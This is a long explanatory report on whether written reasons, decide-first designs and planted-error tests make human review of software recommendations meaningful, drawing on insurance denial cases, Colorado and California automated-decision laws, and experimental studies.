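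A more ambitious check could use software to pick out the dates, names and amounts in a reason and search for them in the case file. "Two sessions, on 3 and 10 March" would pass, while "Does not meet guideline for medical necessity" contains nothing to search for. Reviewers could get past this check by adding true but irrelevant details, such as the patient's age or the date of the claim, and a language model would add them without being asked. The check also can't detect omissions, so a reason could pass even if it left out a letter in the file that contradicts it.

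Another approach is to measure how similar the reasons are across files. One common method divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words they contain between them. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Take these three reasons:

- A: "The file records no physiotherapy before the scan."
- B: "The file records two sessions of physiotherapy before the scan."
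- C: "Nothing shows that this patient tried physical therapy first."

A and B report different facts but score 0.6 because they share six of ten words, while A and C score 0 despite meaning the same thing. A manager who penalised high scores would therefore discourage consistent wording and reward paraphrases, which a language model can produce in any quantity. Other software compares meanings instead of words and would match A with C, but it would also flag reviewers who correctly gave the same reason in identical cases. A high score is therefore best treated as a reason to check some of the files.

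The time a reviewer spends on a file can be better evidence than the text of whether the reasons are real. In the back-scan example, the reviewer chose "Deny" 21 seconds after opening a file of at least nine pages, which is too soon to have read it. A long gap is much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have taken a break. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers can leave the file open while they do something else. The minimum would also annoy experienced staff who can settle a simple claim quickly and correctly.

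Decision time can fail to reveal deference. In the competition experiment, screeners took about as long to decide in all three conditions, even though the narratives changed some of their decisions. The countdown may have hidden a difference. The researchers also counted mouse clicks as a sign of engagement. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria and gave a narrative, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Closer reading may have exposed errors, or screeners who already disagreed may have looked for evidence. In either case, the clicks were informative partly because no screener's job depended on them.

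Some people adjust records when they know others will examine them. Brandes cites Chappidi and others, who surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some said colleagues had altered the timing or content of records, put events in more favourable categories or falsified entries.

Where software drafts the reason, an organisation could also log how much of the draft the reviewer changes. A reviewer who never edits anything over hundreds of cases may not be reading the drafts, or may have checked each file and found the draft accurate. Edits don't prove that the reviewer checked the file either, since anyone can change "no record" to "no evidence" without opening it.

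## Does a recorded reason help the person affected hold someone to account?

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home recovering from a shattered shoulder. Her Medicare Advantage insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage its patients' nursing home care. NaviHealth's algorithm estimated that Walter would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day the insurer stopped paying.

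Ross and Herman (2023), two reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained records of the case. NaviHealth repeatedly cited the estimate in its assessments of whether Walter qualified for care. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors cited it again when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Yet medical notes from that June described her as being in severe pain and unable to dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. She was supposed to go home to an apartment where she lived alone.

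More than a year passed before a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter should get thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. By then, she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes.

The medical director's entry was more useful than most of the override reasons that hospital doctors typed, because it gave a figure and its source. NaviHealth told STAT that its prediction tool does not determine coverage and only guides discussions about the care a patient may need, but the director cited the prediction to argue that a patient no longer qualified. The director might have reached the same view without the prediction, so the entry doesn't prove that the prediction determined the outcome. Without the entry, though, an outsider would have only the company's general denial.

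The figure was precise but contained little information about Walter herself. NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, matches a patient to similar people in a database of 6 million patients, using details such as diagnosis, age and living situation, and predicts a length of stay from them. An auditor could confirm that the director had copied "16.6 days" correctly without knowing whether Walter could dress herself on day 17. To contest the figure, she needed evidence about her own condition, which her medical notes contained.

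Writing the reason down did not prevent the denial. The payments stopped even though anyone who compared the assessment with the medical notes could have seen that the two conflicted.

Patients may not know there is a prediction to contest. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who gives free help to Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients. A hospital employee in Massachusetts said she got the same answer each time she asked why an insurer had refused rehabilitation: "The patient can be managed in a lower level of care."

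### An appeal decided without a good reason

Dolores Millam's case shows what can happen when the record contains almost nothing. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. An algorithm used by her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, predicted a nursing home stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical hoist. Her daughter estimated making 100 phone calls to find out why payment had stopped and where her mother could go.

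The daughter appealed to the insurer and then to an outside review body, and lost both times. By the time a judge heard the case, Millam had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. The official record contained no arguments from UnitedHealthcare, only the outside body's finding that Millam had no medical issues requiring daily skilled care. The judge found that the insurer had given no good reason to deny care to a patient who was still "a safety risk", and that her treatment should be paid for in full.

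The insurer's lack of a convincing reason did not help Millam during the phone calls or the first two appeals, but it did once her case reached someone who expected the insurer to have one. A missing reason puts whichever side has to prove its case at a disadvantage. The value of a written-reason rule to the person affected therefore depends partly on whether the patient has to prove that the insurer was wrong or the insurer has to prove that it was right.

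Many disputes end before they reach a judge. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes a man who lost two appeals before his insurer agreed to pay, just as the third hearing was about to begin. He got his money, but paying at that stage also spares the insurer from defending its reasons in front of a judge.

### What Colorado requires

Laws on automated decisions can impose a duty to review, a duty to record or a duty to explain, and an organisation can meet one of these without meeting the others. For example, a reviewer who reads a whole file but writes nothing can meet the duty to review but not the duty to record.

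Colorado imposes part of each of the three duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives organisations duties when software *materially influences* an important decision about someone, meaning that the software's output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act covers insurance claims, employment, lending, health care and several other areas. It excludes content moderation, fraud prevention and money-laundering controls, so it would apply to the denied back scan but not to a closed bank alert or a deleted post.

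After an unfavourable decision, the person affected can ask for meaningful human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information about the software to understand its limits and the main factors behind its output. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the software's output. A physiotherapist's letter on page nine is primary evidence, so a reviewer who read only the software's summary would not meet this standard.

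The organisation must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that it complied with the Act for at least three years. The Act gives software version numbers, logs of changes and documents about risk-reducing changes as examples. It does not require the decider to write down why they made the decision, but an insurer may struggle to show that its reviewer considered the physiotherapist's letter if the reviewer wrote nothing about it.

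Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell the person affected how to ask for more information and use their rights. A letter that reads "Our software recommended denial and a reviewer agreed" might describe that role accurately, but the patient wouldn't know that the problem was missing physiotherapy.

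The state's Department of Law proposed going further in its rules implementing the Act. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft required notices to give the main reasons for the outcome, disclose any score and the data behind it, and identify any missing information. A notice like that would prompt the patient to send in the letter. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that an organisation would not comply with the August draft if it could not explain how the software influenced a decision. Such a rule would discourage organisations from using scores that their staff don't understand.

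The people who write these notices can't explain a decision properly unless the decider has left some account of it. If they have only the score and the outcome, they will probably have to infer the reason, as the researchers did when they searched medical notes to explain empty override boxes. A strict duty to explain can therefore lead an organisation to make its deciders write reasons, even if the law doesn't require it.

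### When the state assumes that a score mattered

A reviewer who agrees with the software might have reached the same conclusion independently. Colorado's rules address this problem with a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning the state assumes something until the organisation produces evidence against it.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Staney's newsletter for recruiters, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026), quotes the adopted text. If an employer looks at a software-generated score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person before or during a decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the outcome.

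In one example from the rules, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. An employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

Useful evidence includes signs that the manager independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. A written reason could support some of this, but a sentence such as "I considered all candidates on their merits" would add little. Interview notes and a calendar showing the interviews would be much harder to produce without interviewing the candidates.

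This approach should make it more important whether a manager decides before or after seeing the score. The presumption would not seem to apply to a manager who records a choice before opening the score, because that manager has not seen it before or during the decision. Employers would then have a legal reason to ask for written assessments before managers see the score, which worked better in the experiments on political views and with Chinese judges.

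Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) explains that the presumption in the August draft was narrower and applied only if the decision was consistent with the output. An employer would then have faced extra duties after agreeing with the software but not after overriding it, much like the rule in the earlier calculation that required reasons only for acceptances. In the text Staney quotes, seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption, but a decision that departs from the score counts as evidence of independence. Employers therefore still have some reason to prefer overrides, though a manager may not notice this incentive if the employer's lawyers handle the consequences.

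At the October hearing on the rules, people disagreed about what to assume when software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some wanted the test to be whether the decider relied on the output, while others supported the presumption. The reliance test is closer to what matters, but usually only the decider knows whether they relied on the output, and people are often poor judges of their own reasons. The presumption is easier to apply because a system log can show whether someone opened the score, but it will sometimes wrongly treat a manager who glanced at the score and ignored it as having relied on it.

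If the employer proves that the manager decided independently, the Act's duties to explain the decision and offer a review no longer apply. Good records of human judgment may therefore leave a rejected candidate with less information than poor records would. That makes sense for a law about software, since a candidate rejected without software would have no rights under it either. But employers would be keeping the evidence mainly to show that they don't owe the candidate an explanation or a review, and the candidate may never see it.

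The organisation must also justify a refusal to review a decision. If it claims a review would not be commercially reasonable, the rules require it to support that claim with specific evidence, considering factors such as the cost and the potential harm to the person. This duty is closer to a compulsory reason than any the Act imposes on the original decider.

According to Staney, an organisation has 45 days to complete a requested review, and AI "may not assist" in it. This should prevent software from drafting the defence of its own recommendation. The time limits are less helpful in a dispute like Walter's, which was about a little over three weeks of treatment. If the notice arrives on day 30 and the patient asks for a review the same day, the answer may come on day 75.

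Colorado's ADMT Act gives people no new right to sue, so only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A patient can ask an insurer for an explanation and a review, but the attorney general has to decide whether the insurer's answer deserves consequences. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes a court order that prevents the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a court rules on a challenge from xAI, which makes the Grok models.

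### What California requires

California's law on workplace decisions, SB 947, requires the review before the employer acts (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on automated software to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies *primarily* on the software's output, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

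This is stronger than Colorado's review in one respect, because the worker does not have to request it after losing their job. But the word "corroborate" directs the reviewer towards evidence that supports the decision. An auditor's supporting memo has the same slant, though it was not measurably less accurate than a balanced one.

The reviewer can also rely on the same data as the software. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for packing too few boxes. The reviewer checks the scanner records, finds the same low numbers and confirms the decision. If the scanner had been faulty for a week, the check would repeat the error. The worker is most likely to know about the fault, so it matters whether they learn what data the employer used.

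The law requires the employer to send a written notice when it tells the worker about the decision, and the worker can then ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the software used. The notice must include statements that the employer relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal, along with whom to contact. It doesn't have to include the reason for the dismissal.

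An employer could put the same sentence about human review in every notice it sends, so in effect the law requires only formulaic text there.

The burden of proof may help workers more than the notice does. In a legal proceeding over the rules on reliance and corroboration, once someone has shown that software was used in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it complied with the law. An employer with no record of the review would struggle to do so. But a worker only receives the notice if the employer accepts that it relied primarily on software. If the employer decides that its reliance was only partial, the worker may not know that software was used at all.

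| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California, SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must review the decision | Afterwards, if the person affected asks and a review is commercially reasonable | Before discipline or dismissal, if the employer relies primarily on software |
| What the organisation must record | Enough to show that it complied, kept for three years | No general duty, but the employer may later have to prove that it complied |
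| What the person affected receives | A description of the decision and the software's role, and more details on request | A statement that a person corroborated the output, and a description of their data on request |
| Must the decider write a reason? | No | No |

Neither state, then, requires the mandatory field described at the start, but both give organisations a motive to adopt one, because a typed reason is an easy way to show that a person was involved. That motive is more about protecting the organisation than informing the patient or worker.

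### Who takes the blame

Critics of human oversight worry that a written reason protects the organisation by shifting blame to the person who made the decision. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, and the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

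Suppose an insurer expects a reviewer to settle 60 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows eight minutes each, although reading a typical file properly takes 20. Before saving each denial, the reviewer has to type a reason and confirm that they have read the file. When a denial turns out to be wrong, the record contains the reviewer's name and false confirmation, but not the target that made the false confirmation almost inevitable. The insurer can then say that its policy required a full review and that one employee didn't do it.

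Something similar could happen at a company like NaviHealth. The company says publicly that its prediction tool is only a guide, so a medical director who relies too heavily on it appears to have misused it. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a group that has reviewed many such denials, told Ross and Herman that the supposed suggestion becomes a "hard-and-fast rule" that the companies try to follow. If he is right, the director's written reason would show who applied the rule but not who turned the suggestion into a rule.

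The cause of the mistake may not matter to the patient at first, because a judge can order the insurer to pay without deciding whether the reviewer, the software or the daily target caused it. But it matters for later patients, because if the insurer disciplines one reviewer and leaves the target and the software unchanged, other reviewers will probably make the same mistake.

But written reasons can also help people hold the company responsible, rather than only its employees. One medical director who cites an estimate looks careless, though if 30 directors cite estimates in the same way across hundreds of cases, the more likely explanation is that the company trained or pressed them to do it. Nobody could see that pattern without written reasons. However, the insurer holds all the reasons and each patient sees at most one, so it usually takes a regulator, a court case or a persistent journalist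 to collect them.

Few employees would write "Followed the estimate because I had eight minutes" in a file that their supervisor reads, even if it were true and could protect them. Their reasons are therefore likely to leave out the pressures that would explain the mistake, just as the Chinese judges rarely mentioned the precedents that seemed to influence them.

Colorado's rules offer a partial answer because the employer, not the manager, must produce evidence of independent review. The employer decides how much time and authority the manager has for that review. An employer that allows eight minutes for a 20-minute task would have trouble proving that the manager had the time reasonably necessary. Saying that a human made the final call is not a rebuttal by itself, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes.

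### Why people still need something to contest

The main reply to the critics is that blame-shifting would continue without a recorded reason, and the person affected would have nothing to challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules, argues that a right to human review must let people identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them, not just invite them to appeal. Thornhill wanted the state to require reasons specific to each decision and records of what the reviewers considered.

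The back-scan claim shows why this matters. These are three notices that the insurer might send:

| What the patient reads | What the patient can do |
|---|---|
| "Your claim does not meet our guideline for medical necessity." | Appeal without knowing what to send |
| "Our software recommended denial and a reviewer agreed." | Ask for a review, but still guess at the problem |
| "The guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy, and we found none on file." | Send the letter describing eight weeks of treatment |

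Only the third notice lets the patient correct the mistake with a single document. That would be true even if the reviewer had copied the sentence from the software, so a machine-drafted reason can help the person who receives it even when it is useless as evidence that the reviewer took care.

A well-written reason that omits the real basis for the decision may instead lead the patient to gather the wrong evidence. If the insurer stopped paying because of a predicted discharge date but wrote that the patient had "sufficiently recovered", her doctor might send more notes about her recovery without challenging the prediction. Walter's records were valuable because they mentioned the estimate.

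Recorded reasons also commit the organisation to a position. An insurer that gave a patient physiotherapy as its reason for refusing a scan will look less credible if it argues at the hearing that the scan was unnecessary anyway. Without a recorded reason, it can choose whichever argument looks strongest at the time of the hearing. A reason has this effect only if the appeal body holds the insurer to it, and a vague reason leaves the insurer almost as free to change its argument as having no reason on record.

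### What losing an appeal costs

A successful appeal usually gives patients what they should have had in the first place. That may be too small a consequence to change the organisation's behaviour.

Suppose that covering a patient's care costs an insurer *D*, that a share *a* of wrongly denied patients appeal and win, and that each loss costs the insurer an extra *f* in penalties and legal fees. On average, a wrongful denial costs the insurer *a*(*D* + *f*), while approving the care costs *D*. Wrongful denials therefore save money whenever

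a(D + f) < D, or f < D(1/a − 1)

If the care costs $10,000, the extra cost that would remove the saving is as follows (the figures are invented):

| Wrongly denied patients who appeal and win | Extra cost per lost appeal at which denials stop saving money |
|---|---|
| 10% | $90,000 |
| 30% | About $23,300 |
| 60% | About $6,700 |

A reason that patients can use should raise *a*, because more of them will notice the mistake and know how to prove it. Raising *a* from 10% to 30% would cut the necessary penalty by about three-quarters. Clear reasons and penalties therefore reinforce each other, and a state that wants to impose only modest penalties needs clear reasons more. The calculation holds even if no insurer denies claims deliberately, because an insurer that loses little from its mistakes has less reason to look for them.

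*a* is hard to measure. Patients filed nearly 150,000 requests to review Medicare Advantage denials in 2022, 58% more than in 2020, according to the federal database that Ross and Herman used. Federal records also show that most denials of skilled nursing care are eventually overturned. But the database leaves out the many people who can't fight a denial, and those who do appeal may have the strongest cases, so we can't tell from a high success rate on appeal how many wrongful denials nobody challenged.

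An employer that breaks California's law faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If an employer expected to pay it for one violation in 20, the average cost would be $25 per violation, less than most managers earn in an hour. The law also lets courts award punitive damages and legal fees, which could matter much more to an employer than the $500.

Even a good reason is less useful when an appeal is slow. A doctor who runs a hospice hospital in the Bronx told Ross and Herman that appeals can last two and a half years for patients who have three months to live. Colorado's October draft would have partly addressed this by requiring organisations, where possible, to pause an unfavourable outcome while they corrected the data behind it. A similar rule for nursing home care would keep the insurer paying while someone compared the estimate with the medical notes. This would give the insurer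 an incentive to finish the comparison quickly, whereas Walter bore the cost of waiting in her case.

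## How should the requirement be designed and tested?

An insurer does more good by catching a wrong denial before it takes effect than by reversing it on appeal, because a patient may win the appeal a year after spending her savings. The most direct evidence that written reasons can help with this comes from a classroom study. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a US data science course each wrote a short research proposal, then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and the other four contained planted flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another also had to justify every choice in writing.

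| | Choices only (65 students) | Choices with written reasons (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Median time for all eight choices, among students who did not accept everything | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Having to give reasons made students much better at rejecting bad advice without making them reject more good advice, and it added only about 22 seconds per suggestion. The same kind of requirement, unconditional justification, brought no improvement when Jones and colleagues tested it on people using a decision aid.

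An insurer should still expect written reasons to help less than they did in this study. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than any organisation would tolerate from its software. The students also judged changes to proposals they had just written, so they did not have to search an unfamiliar file. Even with written reasons, they accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

### Recording a judgement before the recommendation appears

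A system can hide its recommendation until the decision-maker has recorded a provisional judgement. Researchers call designs that interrupt the quick acceptance of advice *cognitive forcing*. Other designs of this kind make people wait for the advice or ask to see it.

In an early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation chose correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using a forcing design and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice, but it made no measurable difference to accuracy across all the questions. The figures also combine three forcing designs, so they don't isolate the effect of deciding first.

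Later studies of professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags immediately, while the other eight made provisional diagnoses first. After seeing the flags, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equivalent to about 5% of their initial disagreements with the AI.

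On the findings with the most reliable answers, the radiologists who decided first did slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% accuracy compared with 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% compared with 96%). The study was too small to confirm these differences, but they suggest that deciding first can make people stick to their own answer instead of the software's.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so these doctors had a lot to gain from its advice.

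The transcripts in that trial also suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. An insurer that wants a real second opinion would therefore have to withhold the reviewer's first judgement from the software.

Wider reviews are just as mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people who decide before seeing AI advice rely less on wrong advice, but experts who do so may also neglect advice that is better than their own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when it is right. Interventions made people better at this in seven experiments, made them worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the 22 tested people with relevant expertise. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three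 forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Deciding first has therefore been properly tested, but it isn't a dependable improvement. It makes most sense where staff are good at the task and the software's mistakes do serious harm. It may add little time. Everett and colleagues found an average difference of 57 seconds on cases that took more than ten minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant. The bigger drawback may be that deciders ignore some good advice.

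### Asking for evidence

Students often accepted flawed suggestions with reasons such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", which did not refer to anything in their own proposals. A form could instead include two questions: "Which document did you rely on, and on which page?" and "What in the file counts most strongly against this decision?" A reviewer who missed the physiotherapist's letter would have to answer "nothing" to the second, and a supervisor could disprove that answer by finding the letter on page nine.

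These prompts have been partly tested. Auditors' bias fell more when they justified their process than when they justified their decision, which supports the first question. The results of *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) also support it. When 208 people were asked whether to rely on an AI fact-checker's verdicts, they overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right.

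But the evidence has to be easy to reach. Participants could open it on the same screen, whereas in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, people had to follow links to sources and opened at least one only 22–28% of the time. A claims system should probably show the documents next to the prompt and let the reviewer mark the relevant passage instead of describing where it is.

The evidence for asking about contrary facts is weaker, since auditors who wrote balanced memos were no more accurate than those who wrote supporting ones. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype for eye doctors that included prompts to justify a decision and to consider the opposite, but the study examined the doctors' views of the prototype, not its effect on their diagnoses. Two short questions are probably safer than a long form, given the results of the component memos.

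### Which determinations need a reason

Suppose an insurer makes 500 determinations a day and a specific reason takes three minutes to write:

- A reason for every determination takes 500 × 3 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours a day.
- A reason for a random 10% takes 50 × 3 = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours a day.

Checking the reasons takes longer than writing them. If a reader needs five minutes to compare one statement with the file, checking all 500 takes almost 42 hours, and checking 50 takes just over four.

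The effect of a sample depends on when reviewers learn that a claim is in it. If they learn before deciding, writing reasons can improve only those 50 decisions. If they learn afterwards, they might be questioned about any of the 500, so they have some reason to take care over all of them. The bug experiments used the second method and did not improve accuracy, but participants had little at stake, so sampling has been only partly tested as a way to influence employees.

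A sample also leaves 90% of patients without an individual reason. The insurer would still need to write a short entry for every denial, naming the unmet condition and the missing document. Prescribers filled in a similarly short field accurately when the options fitted their cases.

The insurer could instead require reasons only for high-stakes claims, such as those where a patient would lose care that has already started. It should define which claims count as high-stakes before anyone decides them. If "high-stakes" just means "denied", the rule also makes reviewers more willing to approve, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation of override thresholds. The antibiotic prompt and the New York police order both applied only to certain actions, but neither study compared that with requiring reasons for every action, so this choice is at best partly tested.

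### Why time pressure produces box-filling

If ten reviewers work seven and a half hours each, they have nine minutes for each of the 500 claims. If an insurer requires a written reason for every claim without hiring anyone, writing takes three of those minutes away from reading. A reviewer can avoid this loss by typing a stock phrase in ten seconds, which may even be the more responsible choice for someone who wants to read the file properly. The insurer would need three or four more reviewers to add the writing without cutting the reading time.

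Time pressure can defeat a decide-first rule in the same way, because the system can't check whether a reviewer actually formed the provisional judgement they entered. A reviewer who is behind can click "Deny" on every claim to reveal the software's recommendation, then change the answer to match it. The log will still record an independent judgement for each claim. Managers could look for first judgements entered within seconds of opening a file, and for reviewers who almost always switch to the software's answer.

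When Warren and colleagues set no time limit in their first trial sessions, participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdicts and explanations. The researchers then added a five-minute limit and changed the question, partly to make people engage with the AI. The observation comes from only three sessions, but an insurer might want its staff to concentrate on the evidence in this way.

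Longer reading time may not be enough if reviewers are tired. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a practitioner's blog post, cites research in which performance on monitoring tasks fell measurably within about 15 minutes. It recommends short blocks of review work with protected breaks.

### A reader who can return the reason

The main evidence for a named reader comes from the New York order and from the auditors who expected to meet their reviewer. This evidence tests the idea only partly, because the order may have changed other things besides who read the reasons.

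Checking a random sample is enough to find a reviewer who habitually gives empty reasons. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 claims a day and gives an empty reason for a fifth of them. Someone who checks five of the day's reasons at random has about a 67% chance of finding at least one empty one (1 − 0.8⁵), and a more than 99% chance over a five-day week. The same sample will miss about nine in ten individual mistakes, so it can discourage the habit without protecting every patient.

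When the reader sends back a reason, the insurer should also reopen the determination. Otherwise the reviewer may improve the wording and leave the denial unchanged. The reader should ask for missing facts without indicating a preferred outcome, or reviewers may adapt to that preference, as the auditors did.

Blocking copied text is much cheaper than paying a reader, but none of these experiments tested it. Some of the students correctly rejected all the flawed suggestions and gave the same reason each time, "Not really necessary". A block would have made them reword the reason without improving the decision. It would also catch accurate templates and miss paraphrases, as would a penalty for similar wording. A narrower rule that stops reviewers from pasting the software's own explanation might be worth trying, although they could still retype it.

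### A test with planted errors

An organisation can find out whether its reason field works by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. Airports already do something similar with *threat image projection*, which adds fictitious weapons or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). When screeners spot a fictitious threat, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

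An insurer could run its test in five steps:

1. Senior reviewers take copies of closed claims and agree on the right answer for each from the complete file.
2. The insurer attaches a wrong recommendation to some of these claims and a correct one to the rest. The errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, such as overlooking a letter.
3. It mixes the claims into the ordinary queue and assigns each at random to a screen with a reason field or a screen without one.
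4. It tells reviewers that tests take place, but not which claims are tests. The system holds the results so that they never affect a patient.
5. It records each determination, the time before the reviewer chose an outcome and the time before the record was saved.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about online listings, gives names to the four possible results:

| | Reviewer follows the recommendation | Reviewer overrides it |
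|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

The insurer needs both rows because a field that makes reviewers suspicious of everything would increase both corrective and detrimental overrides. If the insurer also uses a decide-first rule, it should record the initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. It can then count how often reviewers changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

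A third group could be given no reason field but have to wait before choosing an outcome. The judges in Liu's study benefited about as much from a period of deliberation as from writing, so this would show whether a pause works as well for the insurer as written reasons.

**How many errors to plant.** Suppose reviewers catch 50% of planted errors without the field, and the insurer wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (the test's *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of planted errors needed in each group is approximately

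n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm risk and power. The two groups need 334 planted errors in total. If the insurer plants ten a day, or 2% of its 500 daily determinations, the test takes about seven weeks.

The formula treats every case as independent, but a careful reviewer may catch nearly every error and a careless one hardly any. This matters most if the insurer assigns whole reviewers to one screen or the other. The required number then grows by a factor of

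1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of planted errors each reviewer sees and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 to 1. With ten errors each and *ρ* = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and each group needs about 317 errors, which means 32 reviewers per group. Tao and colleagues found large differences between students in how readily they accepted suggestions, so *ρ* could well be higher.

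Assigning cases at random, as in the steps above, removes much of this problem because every reviewer uses both screens. The insurer should still plant more than 167 errors per group, since reviewers may differ in how they respond to the field. Random assignment may also hide some of the benefit, because reviewers who get used to explaining half of their claims may become more careful with the other half.

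Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Claims reviewers could similarly learn to recognise planted errors that look unrealistic.

The rate of deliberate errors in a test matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. In the main set, 12 of 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. On those, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A more recent mammography study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by a single category, which kept them plausible. Rates this high let researchers learn a lot from a few radiologists, but in a claims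 office they could make staff distrust software that is usually right.

The insurer should be cautious about using the results against individual reviewers. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over many images, drawn from a large and representative library, before assessing a screener. With ten planted errors a day among ten reviewers, each reviewer would see about five a week, which is too few to distinguish poor work from bad luck.

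### Reading the results

A higher catch rate doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose the field raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 65%, but also makes reviewers overturn one more in every 100 correct recommendations:

| Share of the 500 recommendations that are wrong | Extra errors caught per day | New errors introduced per day | Net change in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 fewer |
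| 2% | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 more |

In the first row, the insurer spends 25 hours on writing to prevent three mistakes, or more than eight hours per mistake. That could be worthwhile for decisions about nursing home care but not for a small pharmacy bill. In the second row, the same improvement in catching errors leaves patients and the insurer worse off overall, unless the errors caught are much more serious than those introduced. An organisation therefore needs to estimate its software's real error rate separately, because it chose the rate of planted errors itself.

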